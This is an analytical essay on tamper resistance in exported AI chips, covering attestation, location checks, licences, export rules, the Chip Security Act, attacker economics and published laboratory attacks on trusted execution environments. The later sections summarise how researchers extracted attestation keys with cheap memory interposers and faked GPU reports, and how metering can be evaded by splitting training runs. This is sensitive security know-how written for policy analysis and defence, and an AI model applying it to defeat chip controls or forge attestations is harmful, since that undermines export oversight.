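# Tamper resistance in exported AI chips: the standard needed and how to test it

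## Why an exporter would rely on the chip itself

Tamper resistance in an exported AI chip is how well its reporting and control functions keep working once the chip belongs to a buyer who may want to defeat them. "AI chip" here means a processor built to train and run AI models, such as an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU), together with its memory and board. "Exporter" means both the company that sells the chip and the government that licenses the sale, usually the US government because most of the leading designs are American. After delivery, the exporter has few ways to learn where the chips are or what they are doing. One is to build the reporting into the product. Governance features are functions in the chip or server that report on, limit or stop its use under the terms of an export.

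### What the exporter ships

An AI chip is a piece of silicon a few centimetres across. The manufacturer packages it with stacks of fast memory and mounts the package on a board that also carries power regulators and a small flash memory. A server maker then fits several boards, commonly eight, into a machine with ordinary processors, network cards and a small management computer. Servers stand in racks, and the newest systems are sold as whole racks, with dozens of AI chips wired to work as one machine.

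Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages this hardware. Much of it is typically stored in flash memory on the board, where a technician with modest equipment can copy or overwrite it. The root of trust keeps an owner from simply installing altered firmware. It is a small part of the device that holds the device's secret keys and checks everything that starts after it. The usual design puts a short, permanent program inside the silicon, along with a means of checking the chip maker's digital signature. At power-up, the program reads the firmware, checks its signature and halts if the signature does not match. Each layer of firmware then checks the next.

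The maker keeps the private key it uses to sign firmware, but each chip ships with its own secret key, which the factory commonly writes into microscopic one-time fuses. The chip can use this key to sign messages that no other chip could have signed. A buyer who receives a server therefore physically possesses everything in the scheme except the maker's signing key.

### The main governance features

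Attestation is a device's signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. To check it, a remote server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip returns the number and a digest of its firmware, signed with its own key, and the server compares the answer with the maker's records. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. A location check also times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means that the device holding the key is within a certain distance of the server.

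With a time-limited licence, the chip runs only if the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews a code. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed such "operating licenses" and compared them to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Usage metering measures and reports what a chip does, such as how much computation it has performed, so that an exporter could see whether a buyer had carried out a training run above an agreed size. An off-switch is a remote command that disables the chip. If the connection fails, the command never arrives and the chip keeps running, whereas a licensed chip stops when its licence expires.

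Many of the components already exist. CNAS pointed to iPhones, which use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised applications, and to Google, which remotely verifies that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add what AI chips lack, and it considered physical security the main difficulty.

A courier's cash box can illustrate several forms of physical security. Thick steel and a good lock make the box tamper-resistant, because a thief needs an hour and a cutting torch to open it, compared with a minute and a screwdriver for a tin box. A numbered seal across the lid makes it tamper-evident, because the thief can still take the money but the bank will find the seal broken. An ink capsule that bursts when someone drills through the wall makes it tamper-responsive, because the intrusion itself ruins the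 banknotes, even if nobody is watching. A tamper-responsive chip protects its secret keys in a similar way, by erasing them or disabling the device.

A tamper-evident seal is useful only if an inspector checks it, so CNAS recommended tamper-evident chips as a next step for places where occasional inspection is possible, with further hardening later to make visits less necessary. A chip that responds to tampering can work without an inspector, but its sensors need power, and it must not destroy an expensive machine when a technician does routine work such as replacing a fan.

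### Export rules in December 2026

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump announced an exception allowing Nvidia to sell the H200, a Hopper-generation chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, put the change into effect on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Bureau began reviewing such licence applications for China and Macau case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. Nvidia's stronger Blackwell and Rubin generations stayed off limits (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*).

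Under the licence conditions in the Federal Register rule, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the Chinese recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Each chip must also pass independent testing in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). This testing happens before export, so it can't show the exporter what the buyer does with the chip afterwards. The exporter relies mostly on the buyer's word that it screens remote users.

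Trade under these terms was brief. The United States approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing also restricted imports. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that she gave no reason. Nvidia's decision did not change the licensing policy.

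Two days later, another Commerce rule took effect, aimed at Chinese firms that use American chips without importing them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a worldwide licence requirement for chips going to any data centre that supplies more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. The rule also extends licensing, with exceptions, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, and formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. An exporter must obtain enough information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the operator cannot or will not provide it, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Compliance therefore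 depends on the operator's customer records. Usage metering would in principle provide a second source of information, but it would show how much a chip computed, not for whom.

### How chips go missing

Smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips into China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cited an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 alone, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. She did not say who made the estimate. Her interviewee, Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's report on tracking chips, explained why any such figure is imprecise. Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed just over ten schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have used those cases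 to build statistical models, but they have to assume how much smuggling goes undetected. Feldgoise gave 50% and 90% as possibilities, which would make the true total two or ten times the detected volume. The 450,000 figure is therefore good evidence that the trade is large, but it is a poor guide to its exact size.

The way AI chips are made and sold makes them easier to divert. Most American-designed AI chips are made outside the United States, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. It could be diverted at each sale. Supporters of new legislation cited two Justice Department cases, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. One, from November 2025, concerned shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. In the other, from March 2026, prosecutors accused three people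 of conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars.

Officials look for such cases in trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to overseas users. Feldgoise credited these methods with real successes but judged that the system was still struggling. Most of the methods rely on a transaction's paperwork, which a smuggler can falsify at any link in the supply chain, whereas the chip itself passes through every link. Cost is another reason to rely on the chip. In more than ten million scenarios that the CSET researchers simulated, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than location checks that time a chip's replies.

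### The Chip Security Act

Congress has taken up the idea in the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), by 42 votes to 0 according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal training, reproduces the main clauses of the committee text. Under that text, the Secretary of Commerce must, within a year of enactment, require every covered chip that goes abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that enables reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. The requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the date of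 enactment.

The word "mechanism" covers periodic on-site audits and inventories, as well as location checks that time the chip's replies. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cost estimate for the March version, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations (company declarations that involve no cryptography) and location trackers as possibilities. As Rehman reads the text, one of roughly four options is enough, and Commerce chooses which. On that reading, an exporter could satisfy the Act without any new function in the chip. CBO expected the Bureau to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, for tasks such as writing regulations and processing licences. That few extra staff could not inspect hundreds of thousands of chips themselves, so most of the checking would fall to companies or to the hardware.

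The March text requires Commerce to issue a final rule within a year making reporting compulsory. Companies would have to tell the Bureau if a mechanism still cannot confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not been diverted. They would also have to report evidence of tampering or attempted tampering, including efforts to disable, spoof or circumvent the mechanism. The quoted clauses do not specify how tamper-resistant a mechanism must be. Commerce could require stronger mechanisms later, within two years of an assessment due two years after enactment.

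A later version, Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dated 28 June and offered to the House defence bill, is more cautious about reporting, providing only that the final rule "may" include the requirement. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require an off-switch, a geographic lock or any location check that needs physical changes to hardware. It orders a study of methods to prevent tampering, including how susceptible those methods are to manipulation and what it would cost an adversary to defeat them at scale. Under that wording, the first location checks would have to run on chips much as they are now, and research into protecting them would follow.

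Industry has disputed whether even this is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed an MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. But at the end of November it announced that it would require customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits.

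The Act has been moving through Congress as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July, Senator Banks's office (2026) posted a newsletter item that listed it among three chip bills facing opposition from the technology industry as the Senate took up its version of the defence bill. By November all three were in the Senate text, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people who said that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent negotiators needed, gave it on 3 December, and that the bills had changed little. As of 4 December negotiators had not released the final package and Congress had not passed it, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half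 a century. It is not yet known whether the final text will make reporting of tampering a duty, as in the March version, or an option, as in the June version.

### The bottleneck claim

CNAS noted early on that on-chip mechanisms are useful only insofar as they keep working while an adversary tries to circumvent them, and that commercial versions are generally not built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Every governance feature relies on signals from the hardware, and the exporter can interpret those signals correctly only if the hardware is still as the maker built it. Because the buyer controls the hardware, a feature deserves no more trust than the protection around the parts it depends on. On this reasoning, physical protection limits how far the exporter can trust the whole scheme.

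Someone who extracts a device key can produce valid attestations on any computer, since a valid signature shows only that someone used the key. They could also defeat a location check by putting the copied key in a cheap machine at the declared address and running the chip in another country. A licence fails if an attacker can make the security circuit accept an expired code or can turn back its clock, and a meter fails if some of the work goes uncounted. A buyer who can block the shutdown message may not need a laboratory to defeat an off-switch.

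A chip's protection only has to cost more to defeat than the buyer would gain, so how strong it must be depends on the buyer. Feldgoise defended location checks partly on this ground, arguing that they would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, while conceding that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter. An exporter can also make up for weak protection with inspections, or by treating a chip's failure to report as a breach of the licence. Inspections help only partly, because an auditor who counts boards in a rack still needs some assurance that the chips on them are the ones the exporter sold.

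How far an exporter needs to rely on the chip also depends on which kind of cheating it fears. A smuggler sends chips somewhere the licence does not allow, often through a reseller who never switches them on. A trustworthy location check would expose the move even if it revealed nothing about how the chips were used. But a licensed buyer can alter the chips at the approved address while every location report remains accurate. Such a buyer might want to remove a usage limit, hide a forbidden training run or serve customers whom the licence excludes. It lawfully holds the machines for years and has engineers who maintain them daily.

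Both the March and June versions of the Chip Security Act address illegal diversion. If Nvidia's H200 sales to China had continued, the chips would have been in the country of concern with Washington's permission. A location check could have confirmed that they were there, but not whether the buyer was meeting the conditions on remote access. The problems can also occur together, because a smuggled chip ends up with a user who has strong reason to stop it from reporting and who may have far better equipment than the reseller who moved it.

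## Who would attack an exported chip, and what a successful attack is worth

Analysts have sorted possible attackers either by how much they fear discovery or by what they can do in a laboratory. CNAS sorted them by fear of discovery and counted anyone who tries to defeat an on-chip mechanism as an adversary, including an otherwise friendly company that wants to avoid a regulation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) quotes CNAS's definitions of three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to hide what they have done. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out.

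*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers into three tiers by their means. The lowest tier consists of commercial actors who want to escape licensing costs or reporting duties. They mostly attack software and logic, for instance by altering firmware where the start-up checks are weak or by exploiting mistakes in the code that checks a licence. The middle tier consists of well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions. With equipment that anyone can buy, they can work out a secret key from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or disturb its supply voltage during a check so that the check gives the wrong answer. The top tier consists of states, whose semiconductor laboratories can open a chip's package, touch its wiring with microscopic probes, and cut and redraw connections on the silicon with a focused ion beam.

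The schemes agree most closely on their lowest tiers. CNAS's minimally adversarial setting and Ansari's commercial tier both describe a company with a reputation to protect, and Ansari considers signed firmware and a properly enforced root of trust adequate in principle against it. Both schemes also reject "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property. They differ over states. Ansari's goal for the top tier is that an attack should leave evidence for a later inspection. This deters a state that wants to look compliant but not one that has stopped pretending, and Ansari has no separate tier for the second case. A smuggling ring, by contrast, may not care whether a broken seal is discovered but have very little equipment. An exporter therefore has to assess an attacker's means and fear of discovery separately. The means can also change, since a company with government connections may be able to use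 a state laboratory.

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND working paper, traces the security features now on the market to cloud computing, where several customers share one provider's machines. Chip makers designed the features to stop other customers and remote intruders, because the provider, who holds the hardware, has no reason to attack it. The features therefore offer little defence against an owner with physical access. The paper, which Ansari quotes, calls for more research before anyone relies on such mechanisms in an adversary's possession.

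### Attackers who hide and attackers who do not

Petrie and Aarne (2025) discuss secrecy most fully, in *Part II* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG. Their design puts a separate processor next to the AI chip to check its work, and surrounds both with a secure enclosure, a barrier that senses attempts to get inside. In a threat appendix, they consider who would try to defeat the design and how many people those attackers could use.

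A company evading its own country's rules could trust only a few employees, because any of them might turn whistleblower. It would prefer a firmware flaw that it could later pass off as an accident, or it would alter a few machines and report them lost before an inspection. Petrie and Aarne compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let cars cheat their tests. A state secretly breaking a treaty might use hundreds of specialists. A state that had openly abandoned the treaty could have thousands of technical experts look for flaws, then set up a routine process for disabling the protection on one machine after another. These numbers are Petrie and Aarne's judgement, but they rest on the sound reasoning that secrecy limits the size of the workforce, and so the number of chips it can alter.

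A licensed buyer of exported chips usually has reason to hide tampering. If the exporter discovers it, the buyer can lose its next shipment, its technical support and perhaps its access to other American products. But after Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China in November 2026, a customer there who expected no more deliveries had less to lose from discovery than a year earlier. Such a customer could switch from covert to open attacks without buying new equipment.

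Tamper evidence alone gives little protection against the user of a smuggled chip. Possessing the chip is already an offence and no inspector is likely to visit, so a visibly damaged seal does the user no further harm. The user still wants to conceal where the chip is and who has it.

### What the attacker is trying to achieve

A buyer who wants to disable a limit has to change how the chip behaves. RAND's "offline licensing" design, which O'Gara and colleagues describe, combines a licence that permits a fixed amount of computing, a meter that counts the work done, and a throttle that slows the chip when the allowance runs out, in one version to 1% of its normal performance. The issuer signs each licence with a private key that never leaves its premises, and the chip stores only the matching public key. Each licence also carries a serial number to prevent reuse and a device number to prevent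 sharing among chips.

An attacker must alter such a chip, by replacing its stored public key, resetting its meter or disconnecting its throttle, because reading all its secrets would not let them forge a licence. The designer therefore needs to protect the chip against alteration more than against reading. An alarm that only erased the chip's secret keys would not stop these attacks unless the chip needed those keys to compute.

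An attacker can falsify a report by feeding a wrong number to the signing circuit, which will then produce a valid signature for it. This doesn't require tampering with the chip's speed or its signing key. Nvidia's H100, for example, has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power. Firmware can reach them because Nvidia provided them for debugging, and Ansari judges a meter built on them to be the weakest of the available designs. Protection would have to cover the whole path from the counter to the signature.

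Some false reports require no tampering. An operator can pad a training run with irrelevant calculations so that software no longer recognises it as training, or divide the run into pieces. Another RAND analysis, which Ansari cites, showed that someone could in theory present the training of BLOOM, a large language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. No enclosure would prevent this, so the remedy is a better reporting rule and someone who compares reports across facilities.

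A buyer can copy a chip's key to move the chip without failing its location check. The defence depends on keeping the key secret. The attacker must also extract the key without destroying the chip, because the buyer wants to use the chip elsewhere. If the exporter keeps a list of the keys it issued, each missing chip needs its own copied key. An exporter that learns of the theft can cancel the key, but it has no reason to suspect a theft if the copy is well made.

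An attacker may also want secrets other than the chip's own keys. A developer might run a valuable model in a foreign data centre, trusting the hardware to hide the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) from the operator. Petrie and Aarne point out that someone stealing the weights may need to compromise only one device. The thief can also accept destroying that device. A high cost per chip therefore hardly matters to the thief, though it discourages an attacker with 10,000 chips to unlock. Protecting the weights requires encrypting the chip's memory and connections, and an enclosure that erases keys before the attacker reaches them. An exporter concerned only with the location of its chips does not need to demand this protection.

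### Class breaks and per-device attacks

A class break is an attack that, once developed, works on every device of the same design with little extra work. For example, the program that checks firmware signatures might mishandle an unusually long file. Finding the mistake may take a skilled team a year, but afterwards a technician can load the same file onto every chip. A per-device attack requires laboratory work that must be repeated on each chip, such as probing for a key that only that chip contains.

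Most attacks by a serious laboratory would combine the two. Every chip in a product line has the same layout, so the attacker has to map the circuits and find the vulnerable wire only once. The attacker still has to cut that wire on each chip separately, but this tends to get quicker because the team learns from its mistakes and can automate aligning its tools.

A limit's design affects which attacks are possible. A firmware off-switch may depend on a single check, so an attacker who defeats that check defeats the off-switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which independently checks for a current authorisation. In Ansari's example, 10,000 blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an H100. If an attacker had to edit every block and each edit took one hour, one chip would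 occupy a workstation for more than a year.

This arrangement protects well against physical editing but much less well against a design mistake, because a flaw in one block is present in all 10,000. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against power measurement and voltage disturbance, which take up considerable space in smart cards and payment terminals. If an attacker could upset many blocks together with one disturbance through the power supply, they would not need to edit each block separately.

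A maker can sometimes repair a class break after discovering it. CNAS proposed a security module that would prevent the chip from running until its owner installed the latest firmware, which would fix a software flaw across a whole fleet. The repair fails if the attacker has already disabled the module. A firmware update also can't undo physical changes, such as a cut wire.

### When an attack pays

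Protection only has to make an attack cost more than it gains, a test that Petrie and Aarne would apply to most attackers, not all. A simple inequality expresses it. An attack pays when

N(v − m) > F

where N is the number of chips the attacker unlocks, v is the value of unrestricted use of one chip, m is the cost of the work on each chip, and F is the one-time cost of developing the attack. Dividing F by v − m gives the number of chips at which the attacker breaks even.

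In this example, F is $50 million and v is $30,000. These figures, like all the costs in the rest of this section, are illustrative and do not come from any actual attack.

| Cost per chip (m) | Gain per chip (v − m) | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | $30,000 | about 1,700 |
| $2,000 | $28,000 | about 1,800 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | 5,000 |
| $28,000 | $2,000 | 25,000 |
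| $30,000 or more | none | never pays |

A modest cost per chip barely deters anyone. Going from a pure class break to $2,000 of work on each chip adds only about a hundred chips to the break-even number. That number rises sharply as the cost per chip, m, approaches the value per chip, v, and once m exceeds v the attack loses money at any scale.

Raising the development cost F tenfold, to $500 million, also raises the break-even number tenfold, to about 18,000 chips at $2,000 of work each. That would stop a small reseller but not an organisation with access to a large part of the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips. Unlocking all of them would be worth $12.6 billion after the $2,000 of work per chip, far more than any plausible development cost. Against an attacker with many chips, an exporter therefore gets lasting protection mainly from work the attacker must repeat on every chip.

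The value of v depends on how much more the attacker gains from unrestricted use than from the use the licence already allows, so the chip's price is a poor guide to it. If a chip drops to 1% of its speed without a licence, the gain is nearly the chip's whole worth. The gain may be small for a buyer who can lawfully do most of what it wants. A cheap alternative, such as renting computing power abroad, also lowers v. A state with a military purpose, however, may value the chip far above its market price.

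A successful attack is also worth less as the chip ages. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI analysis suggesting that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches. An attack that took two years to develop would miss much of that period, but a second attacker may not need to wait that long. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after someone first demonstrates it, so that more actors find it worth acquiring. Methods of attack probably spread in a similar way. When one group publishes or sells its method, F for the next group may fall from millions of dollars to the price of the instructions.

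The inequality leaves out failed attempts, which can be expensive. Suppose the work costs $2,000 a chip, but one attempt in five ruins a chip that costs $30,000 to replace. The average gain per attempt falls from $28,000 to $16,000, so the attacker must try 3,125 chips, instead of about 1,800, to recover $50 million. Designers can raise the attacker's costs by making the chip fail permanently when an attacker makes a mistake.

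It also leaves out punishment, which affects covert and open attackers differently. If q is the chance of discovery and L the resulting loss, a covert attacker profits only if N(v − m) exceeds F + qL. A buyer with a 10% chance of losing $1 billion in future business has an extra expected cost of $100 million, which raises its break-even point from about 1,800 chips to about 5,400 when m is $2,000 a chip. For an open attacker, L is close to zero. An exporter can therefore supply less tamper-resistant hardware to a customer who has much to lose, provided that inspections have a reasonable chance of discovering an attack.

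In some attacks, altering a few chips can lift a limit on many. Some proposals limit how many AI chips can work together, because training a leading model requires thousands of them to exchange data quickly. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few compromised devices could bridge supposedly separate clusters by passing the averaged results of each training round between them. Even at $200,000 each, altering 100 of these devices would cost only $20 million, and every chip in the combined system would benefit. A limit on cluster size therefore needs much stronger protection on each device than a licence that every chip enforces for itself.

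### Whether state attacks scale

Ansari argues that states can edit circuits and probe chips but that such attacks "do not scale", because attacking thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a highly capable actor. Ansari does not estimate the hours or money involved. Petrie and Aarne leave open whether such attacks scale, which they say depends on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification.

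If each chip needs 40 hours in the laboratory, 10,000 chips need 400,000 hours. That would occupy about 46 stations running day and night for a year, or 200 stations working a single shift. A laboratory with 46 stations would be large, but within reach of a state already spending billions on computing.

The cost may not be prohibitive either. If a station costs $3 million and lasts only one year, and an hour of labour costs $50, the laboratory work would cost $158 million, or $15,800 a chip. With v at $30,000, unlocking 10,000 chips would bring in $142 million after laboratory costs, well above the $50 million cost of development. On these assumptions, the attack is profitable if each chip takes no more than roughly 60 hours. At 400 hours a chip, it would need some 460 stations and cost about $157,000 a chip, more than five times v, and Ansari would clearly be right.

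So the claim holds for slow attacks but not for moderately fast ones. It also depends on how many chips the attacker wants. At 40 hours each, 450,000 chips would keep more than 2,000 stations busy for a year, but a state might be satisfied with the 10,000 chips that its best developer could use for one training run. Before relying on the claim, an exporter needs people to try the attack and measure the time per chip, and it should expect that time to fall with practice.

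#### Shared keys and insiders

If every chip in a product line contained the same secret key, an attacker could spend a year and use up hundreds of chips extracting it once, then use it on all the others, a result known as a class break. Giving each chip its own key prevents this, but the maker's signing key and the licence issuer's key remain common to the whole fleet. Both normally stay outside the chip. Anyone who stole the licence issuer's key could write a valid licence for every device without touching any of them, which would reduce m to almost zero.

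Petrie and Aarne include attacks on this authorisation system among the threats they consider. Their design would accept an update only if enough named parties had approved it, so a thief would have to steal from several organisations or recruit someone in each.

Insiders at the manufacturer are dangerous even without access to keys. An engineer could leak circuit layouts or describe the factory's test modes, saving the attacker much of the reverse engineering. Such a leak reduces F in the inequality. An engineer who secretly weakened a check before production would reduce m as well, for every chip of that design. Two of the flexHEG design goals are that the system should contain no deliberate flaw an insider could exploit and that outsiders should be able to verify this for themselves. Publishing the design helps with verification, but examiners still have to confirm that the factory's chips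 match it.

#### Compromise of the supply chain

Ansari regards supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat from states, so the claim about scale covers only attacks on finished chips. A state could insert a backdoor, a hidden way past the protection, during design, at the foundry that makes the silicon, or at the plant that packages it. Every chip in a production run would then contain the backdoor, so the state would pay for one operation and could bypass the protection on each chip with a signal or a command.

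A state could plant a weakness that doesn't look like a backdoor. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state that helps design a treaty's verification hardware and pushes for an enclosure material that a particular laser can penetrate, or leaves two circuits close enough for one to interfere with the other. They consider such flaws very difficult to rule out. An ordinary export offers fewer opportunities because the buyer doesn't take part in the design. A hostile state would have to recruit someone at the chip company or its suppliers, or break into their computers.

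Later stages of the supply chain are more exposed. If a server maker adds the protective component to a finished board, someone can divert boards before that step and sell them without it. Petrie and Aarne see an advantage in putting the component on the main chip, where the same mask, the stencil that prints the circuits, produces both. A thief could then not obtain the chip without the component, but the foundry would still have to be trusted. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines threats from design through manufacture, finds that no single countermeasure gives sufficient protection, and recommends several layers of defence.

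## What laboratory attacks have shown

Most of the costs in the break-even examples were illustrative, but laboratory experiments provide some real ones. In 2025 and 2026, researchers attacked server processors, management computers and one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, often with equipment that cost far less than an AI chip. Many of the targets sit next to an AI chip or resemble one, so applying the results to the chip itself takes some judgement.

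### Eavesdropping on server memory

An AI server also contains ordinary processors, which are often used to attest to the state of the whole machine. Intel's and AMD's have a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose contents the processor encrypts before sending them to the memory modules. The TEE can also sign an attestation of the software it is running. Intel has two versions, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines, and AMD has SEV-SNP. A bank that rents a cloud server can use a TEE to keep its data from the cloud company's staff.

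In three studies published in autumn 2025, researchers defeated these protections with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and carries the traffic between them. In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used an interposer that only read the traffic, on an Intel server with older DDR4 memory. They compiled a dictionary matching encrypted values to the original data, as Intel explained in its response, and could use it to attack the key that signs the server's attestations. The parts cost less than $1,000 second-hand. A news digest, Briefly's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, puts the time to extract the key at about 45 minutes.

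Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that interferes with memory traffic. KU Leuven put the cost of the module at less than 50 euros. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that it behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects requests for protected addresses to addresses the attacker controls. A defender therefore gains little from checking the memory only when the server starts. The attack worked against both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and it gets past the modern defences in both companies' cloud processors. The same researchers had broken AMD's protection a year earlier with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek.

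#### How repeatable encryption gives away a key

These attacks exploit a shortcut in the way server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against them, explains that the encrypted value depends only on the key, the memory address and the data. As long as the key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address produces the same encrypted value. An eavesdropper on the wire can't decrypt that value but can recognise it when it recurs, and anyone who once learns what data it stands for will know that data each time the value reappears at that address.

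The repetition matters most when the processor signs something. A common signature method uses a secret number once and then discards it. To save time, the processor splits this number into groups of bits and, for each group, fetches an entry from a table it prepared beforehand. With groups of five bits, for example, the table has 2⁵ = 32 entries, and a 256-bit number needs 52 fetches. The eavesdropper sees 32 different encrypted values when the processor writes the table and can then recognise which one each fetch returns, which reveals five bits of the number. Once the eavesdropper has the whole number, they can use it and the finished signature to calculate the permanent signing key.

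TEE.fail also extracted signing keys on an AMD server from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. OpenSSL's signing code takes the same time whatever the secret is, which keeps an attacker from learning the key by timing the code but doesn't stop one who can observe the memory.

Intel's older version of SGX, sold for personal computers, avoided the problem by encrypting differently on every write, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up the varying encryption and the checks that would reveal altered or replayed data. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel has since discontinued the older version, partly because it was slow.

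#### What $1,000 achieved on DDR5 servers

TEE.fail, which came out in October 2025, extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe building the interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and parts from second-hand electronics markets. They recorded the signals with an outdated logic analyser not intended for such work. The whole set-up cost less than $1,000. They say an earlier estimate of around $170,000, which they trace to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* by Lee, Jung and colleagues, was vastly too high.

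The cheap equipment could monitor only one of the 16 memory channels that Intel requires before TDX and SGX will run, so the team altered the operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack", presumably not counting the preparation, and adds that the attacker must also compromise the core of the operating system. That is an obstacle for a dishonest technician who has a few minutes alone with someone else's server, but not for the server's owner, who can install any operating system.

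The team extracted an Intel attestation key from a server that Intel's system still rated as fully up to date, so installing every security patch would not have prevented the attack. With that key they could sign false reports for machines that had no protection. One stolen key could therefore be used to fake reports for a whole fleet, unless the server that verifies them checks that each processor's report is signed with that processor's own key.

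The team also attacked Secret, a working blockchain network whose operators all hold the same master key inside SGX. The network's token was worth about $57 million in total. The researchers used hobbyist equipment to obtain the master key from one operator's machine, which exposed the confidential data of the entire network. This was a class break, made possible by the shared key.

### A genuine GPU report for an unprotected job

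Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a protected mode called Confidential Computing, and can sign a report, called an attestation, that they are genuine and running in this mode. TEE.fail showed that an attacker can pass this check without breaking into a GPU, by presenting the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own.

A customer needs to know that the GPU doing its work is genuine and in protected mode. In the systems the team attacked, the customer relied on the CPU's TEE to show that a GPU's report came from the GPU doing its work. With a stolen Intel key, the researchers could sign a false statement about the CPU and present it with a real GPU's report, and both signatures were valid. They demonstrated this on two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, and ran both without any TEE protection.

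For an exporter, this weakens reports about how chips are used more than it weakens a simple count of them. If the exporter expects a separate response from each of the 1,000 GPUs it sold, the buyer still needs 1,000 genuine GPUs to produce them. But those responses would not show which machine carried out a particular training run. For that, each GPU would have to measure its own work and sign the result with its own key, without relying on a processor that the buyer can impersonate.

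### Why Intel and AMD call these attacks out of scope

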